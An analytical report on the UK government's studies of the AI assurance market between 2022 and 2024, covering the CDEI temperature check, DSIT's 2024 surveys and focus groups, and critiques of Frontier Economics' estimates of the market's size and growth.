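# UK government studies of the AI assurance market, 2022 to 2024

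## What AI assurance is and why the government studied its market

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. It includes audits, tests, impact assessments and certificates, which firms sell much as accountants sell audits of company accounts. The UK government has studied this market twice. In December 2022 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's expert body on data and AI, published *Industry temperature check: barriers and enablers to AI assurance*, a small study of what kept firms from using assurance. In November 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a much larger report, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, which estimated the size of the market and set out a plan to make it grow.

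### How assurance works

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. In *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), the CDEI borrowed five elements of assurance from the accounting profession. The first is a relationship between three parties: whoever is responsible for the system, a practitioner who checks it, and someone who will use the result. The other four are an agreed subject, criteria for judging it, enough evidence of the right kind, and a conclusion. The criteria are the hard part for AI. If nobody has agreed what makes a hiring tool fair, an auditor's report on its fairness is one expert's opinion. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for newcomers, likewise describes a check with no standard behind it as advice rather than assurance.

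In the definition, measuring means gathering data on a system's behaviour, its documentation and how its owners manage it. Evaluating means judging those data against a benchmark, a standard or a regulator's guidance. Communicating means giving the result to people who need it in a form they can use, such as a technical report or a certificate.

The last step matters because people may trust a system that doesn't deserve it and be harmed, or refuse a good system and miss its benefits. The CDEI called the goal "justified trust", meaning that the system is reliable and the people who depend on it have grounds for thinking so.

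### An example: buying a tool to screen CVs

Suppose a recruitment firm wants software that scores applicants on their CVs and cover letters. DSIT's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a guide for organisations that buy such tools, includes a very similar invented case and several related ones.

The firm can start with an impact assessment before it chooses a supplier. It asks whom the software might affect and how, and consults likely applicants. In DSIT's example of software for writing job descriptions, the people consulted worry about wording that would put off qualified candidates, so the buyer has a trained employee review every advert. Software that handles personal data also calls for a data protection impact assessment.

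Once suppliers are bidding, the firm can ask for a bias audit, which compares the tool's inputs and results across groups of people. In DSIT's CV-scoring case, the audit covers sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and finds that the tool may put disabled and neurodivergent applicants at a disadvantage. The buyer still goes ahead with the tool but changes how it uses it. It sends applicants who declare a disability to a human reviewer, tells all applicants about the AI and the human review option, and has the supplier repeat the audit every six months. The human review option depends on applicants being willing to declare a disability.

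Performance testing is simpler. The tester sets a target in advance and checks whether the system reaches it. DSIT gives the example of a tool that transcribes interviews. The supplier claims 97% accuracy for native English speakers. The buyer sets a benchmark of 90%, based on human transcribers, and asks for a test on recordings that include non-native speakers. The tool scores 95%, which satisfies the buyer. A CV screener is harder to test this way because there is no agreed correct ranking of applicants. A test could measure how often the software picks the same people as experienced recruiters, but software that had copied those recruiters' prejudices would score very well. The CDEI pointed out in 2021 that a performance test can show that a system meets its requirements, but not that the requirements were right.

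In certification, which comes last, an independent body attests that a product, or the organisation behind it, meets a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The recruitment firm would learn a good deal about a supplier's procedures from a certificate against this standard, but little about how the tool ranks people. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, checks that certifiers are competent.

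Managers use the audit results to decide whether to buy the hiring tool, and recruiters need them to know when to doubt its scores. Regulators may also ask for the results, including the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which oversees equality law. Applicants have the most at stake, but they will probably never read the audit.

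### Who does the checking

The developer of the CV tool can check it. Developers know the training data and the design better than anyone, but they also have the strongest interest in a favourable result. The deployer, here the recruitment firm, can check it too. It knows its vacancies and applicants, and it will answer for unfair decisions. However, the CDEI observed in *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly with data driven tools* (2021) that recruitment teams often lack the specialist knowledge to assess new technology, and gave this as a reason for wanting independent validation.

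Third-party assurance is assurance by an organisation that neither built nor deploys the system. The UK government's introductory guide gives an example from recruitment, in which a growing company both develops and deploys its own software for sifting candidates and brings in an outside auditor. The auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access to the system, and finds that the model favours candidates from a certain area. Because home address can be a proxy for ethnicity, age or disability, the auditor helps the developers correct the model.

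In that story, the company hands over everything the auditor asks for. The CDEI expected access to be a real obstacle in practice, because firms worried about trade secrets may refuse to open their models and datasets to outsiders. It still thought that checks by developers and deployers alone would often leave people without good grounds for trust, because both have business interests in the outcome. DSIT later published a policy paper devoted to outside checkers, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

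### The 2021 Roadmap and the example of cyber security

The CDEI published its Roadmap in December 2021. Its staff had reviewed the literature, compared AI with older fields of assurance, interviewed experts and run pilot projects with companies and public bodies. They concluded that the UK already had the ingredients of an AI assurance industry, in scattered form, and picked out six priority areas:

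- demand for assurance, which in 2021 came mostly from firms worried about their reputations
- supply, meaning a mix of large and small independent providers
- technical standards, starting with standards for measurement and for management processes, since agreement on acceptable levels of performance looked a long way off
- a profession, with qualifications and accreditation
- regulation, with regulators turning their concerns into requirements that someone can check
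- independent researchers, who would find flaws and report them, as security researchers already do for software

The CDEI warned of ethics washing, where a firm that buys assurance to protect its reputation may pay only for the checks that make it look good.

The CDEI made the economic case for AI assurance by comparing it with two existing industries. According to the CDEI, the UK's cyber security industry employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019. In data assurance, research for the Open Data Institute had counted 890 firms with 30,000 staff. The CDEI inferred that AI assurance was also likely to become a significant industry, and that it would suit the UK's strengths in legal and professional services.

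This is a weak forecast. It shows that checking technology can be a large business, but gives no reason why checking AI should follow the same path. One reason it might not is that a company that buys cyber security is mostly protecting itself, while a company that pays for a bias audit is largely protecting job applicants and may be less willing to pay. Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, still used the figure in his foreword to the UK government's guide of February 2024, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, used it again in his foreword to the DSIT report that November. Both put it in the present tense and did not mention 2019.

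The CDEI also did not specify what the £4 billion measures. "Contributed to the economy" usually refers to gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it. For example, an audit firm that bills its clients £1 million in a year and spends £300,000 on cloud computing, software licences and outside testers has revenue of £1 million and GVA of £700,000. Wages are not subtracted, because they are part of the value the firm adds, along with its profits. Adding up revenues would count the outside testers' fee twice, once in their own revenue and again in the audit firm's, and GVA avoids this. DSIT's headline estimate in 2024 is in GVA, so comparing it with another industry's revenue would make AI assurance look smaller than it is.

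### Why leave the checking to a market

In March 2023 the government published a white paper on AI regulation that set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. Existing regulators were to interpret these in their own sectors. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, and the financial regulator with AI in lending. The principles describe outcomes, and as the CDEI pointed out in *From principles to practice* (2023), someone has to test whether a given system achieves them. No regulator has enough staff to examine every AI system used to screen CVs in the country.

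The CDEI had already argued that private firms should do much of the checking. Regulators could then save their limited resources for risky, contested or novel uses of AI, while a market that can grow with demand handled ordinary good practice. The CDEI expected that regulators would fall behind and hold up innovation if they did all the checking, and that others would have little reason to believe developers who did it all themselves. Private firms could also judge a system against an industry code or a buyer's own values where a precise legal rule would be very hard to write. Assurance could also help exporters, who have to show foreign regulators and customers that their products comply with rules abroad.

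The prospect of growth was part of AI assurance's appeal to the government throughout. Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, advised reading the roadmap as one part of a wider industrial and legislative agenda. They were sympathetic to the roadmap and had a stake in it, since all six worked at Holistic AI, a company that sells AI assurance and that the CDEI had used as an example.

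The CDEI raised versions of two serious objections. One is that private checking can fail badly even in mature industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top grade to mortgage securities that turned out to be nearly worthless. Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat in emissions tests.

The other objection is that light regulation weakens demand for assurance. Firms buy assurance partly because the law requires them to prove something, and the CDEI listed legal compliance among the forces that would drive a mature market. It also foresaw friction between regulators who want rules they can enforce and a government reluctant to write them. With few rules, firms lose one of their main reasons to pay for checks, and the government has to hope that reputation, customers and prudence will be enough. The only way to learn whether they are is to ask firms. The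 Labour government elected in 2024 announced binding requirements for the handful of companies building the most powerful systems, but according to DSIT it kept the sector-by-sector approach for everything else.

Some early evidence about firms came from a survey that the CDEI released nine days after the Roadmap. According to the announcement, *New research reveals the most pressing opportunities and barriers to trustworthy innovation*, the polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 965 businesses in eight sectors between March and May 2021, including sellers, users and non-users of data-driven technology. Seventy per cent wanted more information on the legal requirements for collecting, using and sharing data. In *Addressing barriers to responsible innovation* (2021), the CDEI reported a figure of 78% for businesses that used such technology extensively, so experienced users still needed this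 information. Among regular users, 19% said that a lack of in-house skills for ethical governance held them back. The survey asked about data-driven technology in general, so it suggests gaps that assurance providers might fill but does not show that businesses would pay them to do so.

### The unit behind the studies

The CDEI dated from 2018. The government created DSIT on 7 February 2023 from parts of two older departments (DSIT, 2026). Later documents sometimes credit DSIT with the temperature check, which predates the department by two months.

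On 6 February 2024 the CDEI was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) to reflect its mission more accurately, according to DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024). Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, confirmed to Parliament in October 2025 that the new name had not changed the unit's remit, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

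The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit commissioned the research for the 2024 report. Eleven weeks after publication, it announced its break-up in a last blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Its work on AI assurance passed to a new AI Opportunities Unit, also inside DSIT.

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished DSIT too, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet assigned AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that AI growth policy had gone to the business department. AI assurance seems to belong there as well, but the fact sheet does not mention it. Ministers admitted in September that a few policy areas still had no department, and MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers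 after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) adds that they expected to settle the matter by the end of the month.

### The studies at a glance

Outside contractors did the research for the 2024 report. DSIT hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the market's size and room for growth, as the firm describes in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. Houghton and King (2024) wrote up the survey and interviews for another consultancy, DG Cities, in *AI Assurance Taxonomies*. A third firm, Thinks, ran focus groups with the public.

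| Published | Study | Carried out by | Method | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Business survey | Ipsos MORI for the CDEI | Survey | 965 businesses in eight sectors |
| December 2022 | Temperature check | CDEI | Questions to industry about barriers to assurance | A small number of firms in three sectors |
| November 2024 | Economic assessment | Frontier Economics for DSIT | Economic analysis of the market | Firms supplying AI assurance in the UK |
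| November 2024 | Industry survey | DG Cities (Houghton and King) for DSIT | Online survey | 1,347 business leaders in seven industries |
| November 2024 | Sector interviews | DG Cities (Houghton and King) for DSIT | Qualitative interviews | 30 senior business leaders in connected and automated vehicles, financial services, and HR and recruitment |
| November 2024 | Public attitudes | Thinks for DSIT | Focus groups | 35 members of the public |

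## What businesses and the public said in 2022 and 2024

The 2021 Roadmap described what an AI assurance market would need. The CDEI then spent much of 2022 asking firms what kept them from using assurance. In 2024 DSIT published answers to related questions from a much larger group of business leaders and a small group of members of the public.

### Who took part in the temperature check

The CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022) draws on four sources. In March and April 2022 the technology minister hosted two roundtables, one for AI developers and one for companies that sell assurance. A symposium followed in July at techUK, a trade association for technology companies, according to techUK and the CDEI's *AI Assurance case studies*. CDEI staff also held semi-structured interviews, which follow a list of topics but leave room for follow-up questions, with an unreported number of people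 from start-ups, smaller firms and multinationals. The last source was an online survey, which drew 41 responses and was aimed at three sectors: HR and recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles (CAV), meaning self-driving and networked vehicles.

The CDEI's *Research into AI assurance methods* (2022) announced the survey on 10 October, and the results came out on 7 December. In a launch post, *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), the CDEI said it had picked the sectors because AI creates different dangers in each: discrimination in hiring, fraud and cyberattack in finance, and deaths or injuries on the road. It hoped this mix would reveal most of the barriers that other industries would face.

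The temperature check is better evidence of what slows down firms interested in AI assurance than of why other firms never start using it. People who accepted an invitation to the minister's roundtable were likely to know about AI assurance already. So were those at the symposium, where techUK's members were to present techniques they already used, according to techUK's *AI assurance symposium*.

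### What participants wanted

Most participants treated AI assurance as one part of managing risk. They mentioned impact assessments more than any other technique, often as a first step that showed which other checks a system needed. They wanted the amount of assurance to match the risk, so a low-risk tool might need only an impact assessment, while a high-risk one would also go through performance testing and more formal checks. They gave two main reasons for using assurance. It could give them a competitive edge by earning customers' trust and avoiding bad publicity, and they expected laws, including the EU AI Act, to make some of it compulsory.

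Many participants preferred outside tools and services to in-house ones because an outsider is impartial. However, they doubted that outside providers were consistent or rigorous, and they wanted a certification or accreditation scheme to show which ones were good. Some participants sold assurance themselves, and the CDEI did not separate their views from those of potential customers. It is therefore hard to know how much of the enthusiasm for third-party assurance came from potential customers.

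Participants across sectors described several barriers to AI assurance. Some developers' employees did not know what risks AI poses, or knew but could not reduce them, and organisations that bought AI often did not realise that they might have to monitor it. Senior managers who had never heard of responsible AI did not fund it. Smaller firms found technical standards expensive and slow to adopt. Buyers struggled to compare providers, who might measure systems differently. Firms also hesitated to pay for a technique that future regulation might make irrelevant.

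### Barriers in the three sectors

The CDEI asked survey respondents to choose the three most pressing barriers in their sector, then rated barriers as high, medium or low priority. It warned that a barrier with no rating may still exist, but that respondents thought it less important than the others. The table gives the ratings from the three sector chapters and notes where the CDEI's summary table differs.

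| Barrier | HR and recruitment | Finance | CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Lack of awareness of techniques | Medium | High | Low |
| Lack of awareness of standards | No rating | High | High (summary: Medium) |
| Relevant standards not available | No rating | High (not in summary) | High (not in summary) |
| Lack of signposted best practice | No rating | High | High |
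| Regulatory uncertainty | No rating | High | Low |
| No way to recognise assurance efforts | No rating | Low | High |
| Lack of guidance | No rating | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of choosing a technique or standard | Low | Medium | Low |
| Cost of standards | No rating | Low (summary: no rating) | Low |
| Lack of international interoperability | Low | Low | Low |
| Complexity of standards | No rating | Low | Low |

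Lack of skills is the only barrier rated high in all three sectors. In recruitment, the CDEI attributed it to firms buying their software from outside suppliers, having few AI specialists, and tending to assume that the supplier has done the necessary checks. That assumption probably also explains some of the lack of demand, since a firm that thinks a product has already been checked has no reason to pay for more checks.

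Finance firms had a regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and long experience of audit, but they had difficulty working out how to adapt these to AI. Some participants thought the sector's existing methods might be good enough and were wary of new standards.

Vehicle companies wanted certificates or kitemarks to prove their efforts to customers. They also complained that relevant standards did not exist, although a public database listed more than 175 for automated driving. The CDEI concluded that companies did not know about them. If so, writing more standards would not help much. The survey recorded what respondents believed about their sector, which was not necessarily accurate.

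### How far the ratings can be trusted

If all 41 respondents chose three barriers each, they made 123 choices. The sector tables have 39 cells (13 barriers for each of three sectors), so each cell had about three choices on average. One more respondent could easily have changed a rating. The CDEI did not publish the number of respondents in each sector, or how many choices a barrier needed to be rated a high priority.

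It did suggest that recruitment might have so few rated barriers because fewer people from that sector had replied. If the ratings depended only on how many people chose each barrier, four people could have produced the whole recruitment column: all four chose skills and demand, two also chose awareness of techniques, and the other two each chose one low-rated barrier. There were probably more than four, but ratings that so few people could have produced are not enough evidence that recruiters worry less than banks about, for example, the complexity of standards.

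The tables are also inconsistent with each other and with the text. Lack of awareness of standards in the vehicle sector is a medium priority in the summary but a high priority in the sector chapter. The summary omits the unavailability of standards, which is a high priority in two sectors.

Regulatory uncertainty is the barrier whose ratings are hardest to reconcile with the text. It is rated high only in finance, but it is not among the key barriers discussed in the finance chapter. In the recruitment chapter, it has no rating in the table, but a paragraph below describes it as a key barrier because several regulators share responsibility for hiring and none specialises in it. The CDEI combined its sources without marking which finding came from which, so that paragraph may be based on the interviews. The missing rating may also reflect how little recruiters knew about their duties, since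 those who did not know they had to monitor their software would be unlikely to worry about the rules for monitoring it.

The CDEI also listed lack of money as a common barrier, especially for small firms, but the cost of standards got a low rating or no rating in every sector. Both findings could be true if cost matters a great deal to small firms and they were a minority of respondents. This is a guess, because the CDEI did not break the survey down by firm size.

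The finding about skills is sturdier, because it held in all three sectors and the wider discussions pointed the same way.

### The remedies proposed in 2022

Participants asked mainly for information. They wanted practical guidance, a library of techniques with examples, free tools for small firms, and definitions of words like "fairness" that non-technical staff could follow. They also wanted regulators to explain which kinds of assurance would help them comply with which rules, at home and abroad.

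The CDEI matched each prominent barrier to a remedy, and many of the remedies already existed. It offered an online course and its recruitment guidance to address the lack of skills. To make standards better known, it pointed to the AI Standards Hub, a website with a searchable collection of them. It promised a portfolio of case studies for spring 2023, and techUK's *Event Round-Up* (2023) had reported the portfolio's launch by mid-July. Its answer to regulatory uncertainty was the government's forthcoming white paper.

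Guidance is cheap and suits firms that want to use assurance but don't know how. It does less to address a lack of demand, and the CDEI proposed showing firms the benefits of assurance to deal with that problem. The list also contained no scheme for accrediting assurance providers, although participants had asked for one.

### The 2024 survey and the 44% figure

For the 2024 report, Houghton and King worked with the polling company YouGov on a far larger survey, of 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries. They also interviewed 30 leaders from organisations that developed or deployed AI, in the three sectors covered in 2022. They mainly studied which terms businesses recognised, used and liked. DG Cities' *How are UK banks defining AI assurance?* was a public call for professionals working on AI in finance to take part, and people who answer such a call are likely to be more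 interested in the subject than their colleagues.

The best-known result is that only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with UK regulations. DSIT attributed this to "survey respondents" in general, but Houghton and King explain that they asked leaders whose organisations already used AI about compliance. The figure therefore excludes businesses that do not use AI and does not represent 44% of all 1,347 respondents.

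Houghton and King also report reasons for the discomfort. The most common was a lack of understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%), followed by limited understanding of assurance techniques (50%) and of AI assurance more broadly (48%). In their conclusion, they link the 52% to leaders who were not comfortable. If everyone outside the 44% answered that question, about 29% of AI-using leaders (52% of 56%) cited poor understanding of the regulatory approach.

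Houghton, the lead researcher, reports in *Understanding how we describe trustworthy, responsible and ethical AI* that 44% of businesses using AI were confident of showing compliance, but says a few paragraphs later that 44% were not confident. The second version is probably a mistake. Some of the other 56% may have been neutral or unsure rather than uncomfortable.

The medical and manufacturing industries were more comfortable than average, and media and marketing were the least comfortable. Houghton and King suggest that heavy regulation may have helped the medical sector, where AI tools are also more mature. Nobody checked whether the firms that felt comfortable actually complied.

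Houghton and King's summary also leaves out the dates of the survey, the wording of the questions and any weighting of the answers. It refers readers to a longer report on the sectors, which is not among the documents on DSIT's publication page.

### Which techniques businesses recognised

Familiarity with assurance techniques varied widely. Almost all respondents knew of risk assessment (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or conformity assessments (61%), which check a product against set requirements. Only 37% had heard of model cards, short documents that describe what an AI model is for and how well it works. Red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults, was the least known (35%).

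The high figures probably have little to do with AI. A manager may recognise the term "risk assessment" without ever having seen one for an AI system, because offices carried out risk assessments for fire and heavy lifting long before they used AI. Houghton and King observe that the familiar terms belong to established business processes. Asked which terms organisations used for making sure AI works as intended, a third of respondents said they did not know.

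### What to call it

Only 10% of the 1,347 respondents chose "AI assurance" as their preferred term for the processes that ensure AI works as intended. "AI governance" was the most popular term, with 30%, followed by "AI quality assurance" with 20% and "AI risk management" with 13%. Large organisations were more likely to choose "AI governance" than small and medium-sized ones (34% compared with 24%).

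The two terms containing the word "assurance" attracted 30% between them, as much as "AI governance", so the word had more support than their separate figures suggest. Governance also covers who may approve a system and who answers for it, so some respondents may have been choosing a broader activity as well as a different label.

Preferred terms varied with each industry's existing practices. Thirty per cent of respondents in financial services used "AI risk management", against 19% in retail, and one banker interviewed found "AI assurance" "too woolly". Some vehicle companies were comfortable with assurance because they had tested vehicles for safety for years. Industries also differed over what to call AI that behaves as it should. "Responsible AI" was the most common term overall, at 38%, ahead of "trustworthy AI" (28%) and "ethical AI" (20%), but in medicine and health sciences "ethical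 AI" reached 38%. Finance interviewees associated "responsible" with banking reform after 2008, and Houghton, in *AI in public services*, describes banks building their AI strategies on the principles of responsible banking.

Only 6% of respondents saw no barrier to understanding the terminology. The most common complaint, made by 31%, was the lack of international standardisation. DSIT responded with a tool for translating terms between sectors and countries.

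A vehicle developer in the interviews thought the confusion over terms came from a deeper problem. People have to decide what they are trying to prove and how much evidence is enough before they can name a check, and a glossary can't make those decisions for them. The confusion also makes the market harder to study, because a bank that spends heavily on "AI risk management" might truthfully tell researchers that it buys no AI assurance.

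### What the public thought

*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), by Thinks Insight & Strategy, is based on online focus groups with 35 people across the UK who had varied backgrounds and levels of confidence with technology. Each person took part in two 90-minute sessions, a week apart. The first covered AI, trust and first impressions of assurance. The second covered particular kinds of assurance for driverless cars, personalised healthcare, lesson planning and unlocking a phone by facial recognition.

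None of the participants had heard of "AI assurance", but they grasped the idea quickly by comparing it with car safety tests and inspections. They cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They did not trust developers to judge their own products, because developers profit from releasing them. They wanted an independent body with the right expertise to do it instead.

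Members of the public did not want much detail. In everyday life they relied on familiar brands, recommendations and symbols such as the lion stamped on British eggs, and most liked the idea of a certificate for AI for the same reason. But many of those less confident with technology would not trust a driverless car even if it had a certificate.

Terms familiar to businesses often failed to reassure the public. Almost all business leaders knew of compliance audits, but focus group participants found the phrase vague and not very reassuring. They thought an "impact assessment", the technique firms mentioned most in 2022, checked how well a product worked and was probably done by the company that made it. They found "safety testing" and "risk assessment" much more reassuring. Thinks mostly discussed each set of terms alongside a single example, such as driverless cars for safety terms, so participants'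 feelings about the example may have affected their reactions to the terms.

Participants found fairness harder to grasp than safety. Most struggled to see how software could treat job applicants unfairly, although some from ethnic minorities raised bias as a risk. This makes it less likely that public pressure will lead firms to pay for bias audits, since people are unlikely to demand protection from a harm they do not recognise.

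DSIT used the focus groups to argue for a larger supply of third-party assurance. The evidence better supports the case for independent checks than the case for a market in them. Participants mentioned the FCA and the schools inspectorate Ofsted as models of a trustworthy checker, and the NHS and the British Medical Association for healthcare. None of these is a company that sells audits. Participants responded poorly to the phrase "trusted third party" because they could not tell whether it meant an independent body or a business. Some saw a role for government in certification, while others doubted its competence. The focus groups had 35 participants, too few to show how common any of these views is in the country.

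### Comparing 2022 with 2024

In both 2022 and 2024, businesses complained that they lacked knowledge of AI assurance and its techniques, were unsure what regulation required of them, and encountered inconsistent methods or language. Firms in 2022 and members of the public in 2024 also wanted independent checkers.

Evidence from other groups makes it more likely that these problems are real. The CDEI's 2021 business survey had already found skills gaps and a need for legal guidance. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, reported in *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* that assurance providers said they wanted clear regulation, accepted standards and agreed definitions. In 2025 DSIT still listed quality and skills among the main challenges for third-party assurance.

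These findings do not show whether the barriers grew or shrank between 2022 and 2024. In the temperature check, a small, self-selected group ranked the obstacles to using assurance. The 2024 figures come from a much broader sample, and AI users gave the reasons about regulation and skills to explain why they were not comfortable demonstrating compliance. A ranking also does not measure how serious each barrier is, so respondents could still have put lack of skills at the top in 2024 even if every barrier had become half as serious.

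The published results of the 2024 survey contain nothing comparable to some of the 2022 barriers, including lack of demand and the cost of standards, so they don't show whether those barriers had faded. The businesses using AI had probably changed too. ChatGPT was released a week before the temperature check, and by 2024 AI users included many businesses that had only just started. Even the same question might have drawn different answers because different firms could answer it.

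## How the 2024 report measured the market

The surveys and focus groups could not show how much was being spent on AI assurance, so DSIT hired Frontier Economics to estimate it. According to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, the contract was worth £159,725 and ran from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024. Sarah Snelson and Vladislava Bar-Katz wrote the resulting report, *Economic Assessment of the AI Assurance Market*, which a report from Imperial College London dates to May 2024. DSIT published it that November as the first annex to its own report.

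### The headline figures

Frontier estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the UK, and that they had 12,572 workers and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added. DSIT divided the firms into four types and left out charities, universities and research institutes, because they don't sell commercial services.

| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
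| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The totals work out at about £80,000 of GVA per job. That is plausible, since the whole UK AI sector produced about £74,000 per job in 2022, based on the figures in DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023). But this comparison does not check the number of jobs, which total GVA also depends on.

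The specialised companies contributed £0.36 billion, an average of about £4.3 million each. At £80,000 per job, the average company would have more than 50 staff. But DSIT describes these companies as mostly microbusinesses, which have fewer than ten staff, and other small and medium-sized firms. A few larger companies probably produce most of the total, and the typical specialised firm is much smaller than the average.

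Specialised companies and AI developers together employ 96% of the workforce. The other 215 firms, 41% of the 524, employ about 500 people in total, or two or three each on average. Frontier could have missed most of these firms without much effect on its estimate of the number of jobs.

The total looks large for a market that DSIT calls nascent. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the AI sector's GVA at £5.8 billion in 2023, so AI assurance would equal about a sixth of it. The two figures cover slightly different firms, because the sector studies exclude companies that only use AI. Either checking is a big part of building AI, or Frontier defined assurance broadly.

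### Missing steps in the method

In its main report, DSIT does not explain how Frontier found the firms, what a firm had to sell to count as a supplier, or how Frontier estimated jobs and GVA. DSIT also reports that between 47% and 69% of suppliers are in London, without explaining why the range is so wide.

Frontier had done a similar count for the data assurance study that the CDEI cited in its Roadmap (Frontier Economics, 2021). It worked with glass.ai, whose software reads websites. According to the Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market*, the researchers used software to read the websites of more than two million UK businesses, and also used news, social media, events and company records. In *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*, Frontier calls the result a dataset of firms' own descriptions of their services.

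This is a sensible way to find an industry that has no code in official statistics, but it measures what firms advertise. A consultancy with a web page about data audits may count as a supplier even if it has never sold one, and a firm that does the same work but calls it something else may not count. It is unclear from DSIT's main report whether Frontier used the method again for AI assurance.

The hardest step is separating assurance from the rest of a firm's business. Suppose a company with 400 staff builds diagnostic software for hospitals, and 20 of its engineers test it. If they also test other companies' software for a fee, that work clearly belongs to the AI assurance market. If they test only their own company's product, nobody buys assurance from them, and whether to count them depends on how the market is defined. AI developers are the largest group of suppliers, so this choice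 could change the total greatly. The presence of 33 "in-house adopters" suggests that Frontier counted at least some internal work, but DSIT does not define the category.

It is also unclear what counts as assurance. DSIT includes both technical tools for assessing AI systems and a broader group of products such as consulting, training and help with procedures. The assurance providers that the DRCF interviewed for its 2024 review were similarly varied. Their services ranged from light-touch advice to checks on a system's whole life cycle, and their methods from governance reviews to technical tests. DSIT, citing the same review, adds that larger providers tended to offer full audits, while smaller ones tended to offer more hands-off governance reviews. The £1.01 billion probably includes some spending on what the government's introductory guide would class as advice rather than assurance.

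DSIT also reports that the UK market is bigger, relative to the economy, than those of the US, Germany and France. A footnote explains that the comparison uses total GDP in 2023, but DSIT gives no market size for any of the other countries. The American economy was about eight times as large as the British one that year, so the American market could be seven times the size of the UK's and still be smaller relative to GDP.

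How Frontier searched for foreign firms affects the ranking, because "AI assurance" is largely a British term. DSIT notes that the US standards body NIST uses the term "AI risk management". A search for British terms would undercount American firms, and a search in English would miss some German and French ones. The ranking could be correct, but readers can't check it from the main report.

### From 17 specialised firms to 84

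DSIT's most striking evidence of growth is that the government's 2023 sector study found only 17 specialised AI assurance companies, compared with 84 in 2024. That study was published in March 2023 and used data from 2022. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* is a later study, commissioned in early 2024.

The consultancy Perspective Economics led the March 2023 study, and glass.ai again did the web reading. The methodological appendix to DSIT's *AI Sector Study* describes a long list of 3,421 companies, which the researchers cut to 3,170 using 217 keywords and categories. They called a company "dedicated" if its main source of revenue was a proprietary AI service, product, platform or piece of hardware. Language models then assigned each company to one business model and one main capability. The 17 were "dedicated AI assurance companies", a term the researchers did not define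 separately.

In 2024 a company counted as specialised if it provided assurance "as part of their core offering", which is a looser test than the earlier study used. For example, a firm that earns 70% of its revenue from a machine learning platform and 30% from tools for detecting bias could well pass the 2024 test, but would probably have been classified under machine learning in the earlier study.

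The financial figures also suggest that the two studies counted different things. The 17 companies had combined revenue of just over £34 million, or about £2 million each. About two years later, the 84 companies had gross value added (GVA) of £360 million, more than ten times as much. The gap in revenue would be even larger, because GVA is smaller than revenue.

Some of the growth is surely real. Eleven of the 17 firms had started since 2017, so the field was already attracting new firms, and interest in AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT. DSIT's main report does not give the founding dates of the 84 firms, which would show how many were new and how many the earlier researchers had missed or classified differently. DSIT says that 80% of UK-based specialised firms show "growth signals", but does not explain what those signals are.

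### The 161 firms and the confusion with revenue

DSIT's 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance gives two different company counts for the same market. The minister's foreword refers to "over 524 companies", while the introduction cites the November 2024 analysis for "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms".

No combination of the four types adds up to 161. The figure might be the number of suppliers with headquarters in the UK, which would fit the words "UK-based". In that case, more than two thirds of the 524 would be foreign companies with British operations. That would be surprising, since only 10% of the AI companies in the March 2023 study had headquarters abroad. DSIT does not explain the figure, and 524 is the only count that the main 2024 report supports.

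Some readers have also mistaken the £1.01 billion, which is gross value added (GVA), for revenue. *Where are we now with AI assurance*, a March 2025 article from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, made this mistake. DSIT's wording made the error easy, because the executive summary says that the 524 companies "are generating an estimated £1.01 billion" and the label GVA appears only later.

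Revenue could be much higher than GVA. In the March 2023 study, large AI companies produced 60p of GVA for every £1 of revenue, and the sector as a whole produced about 35p. At those ratios, £1.01 billion of GVA would mean revenue of £1.7 billion or £2.9 billion. Assurance firms that mostly sell their employees' time may have a higher ratio, which would bring the revenue closer to £1 billion.

### The gap between supply and possible demand

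Frontier estimated that buyers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more on AI assurance than suppliers were taking in. DSIT describes this as the gap between market turnover and "possible market demand expenditure". DSIT does not give the turnover, but it must be higher than GVA, so possible demand was at least £2.1 billion at the low end of the range and £6.1 billion at the high end.

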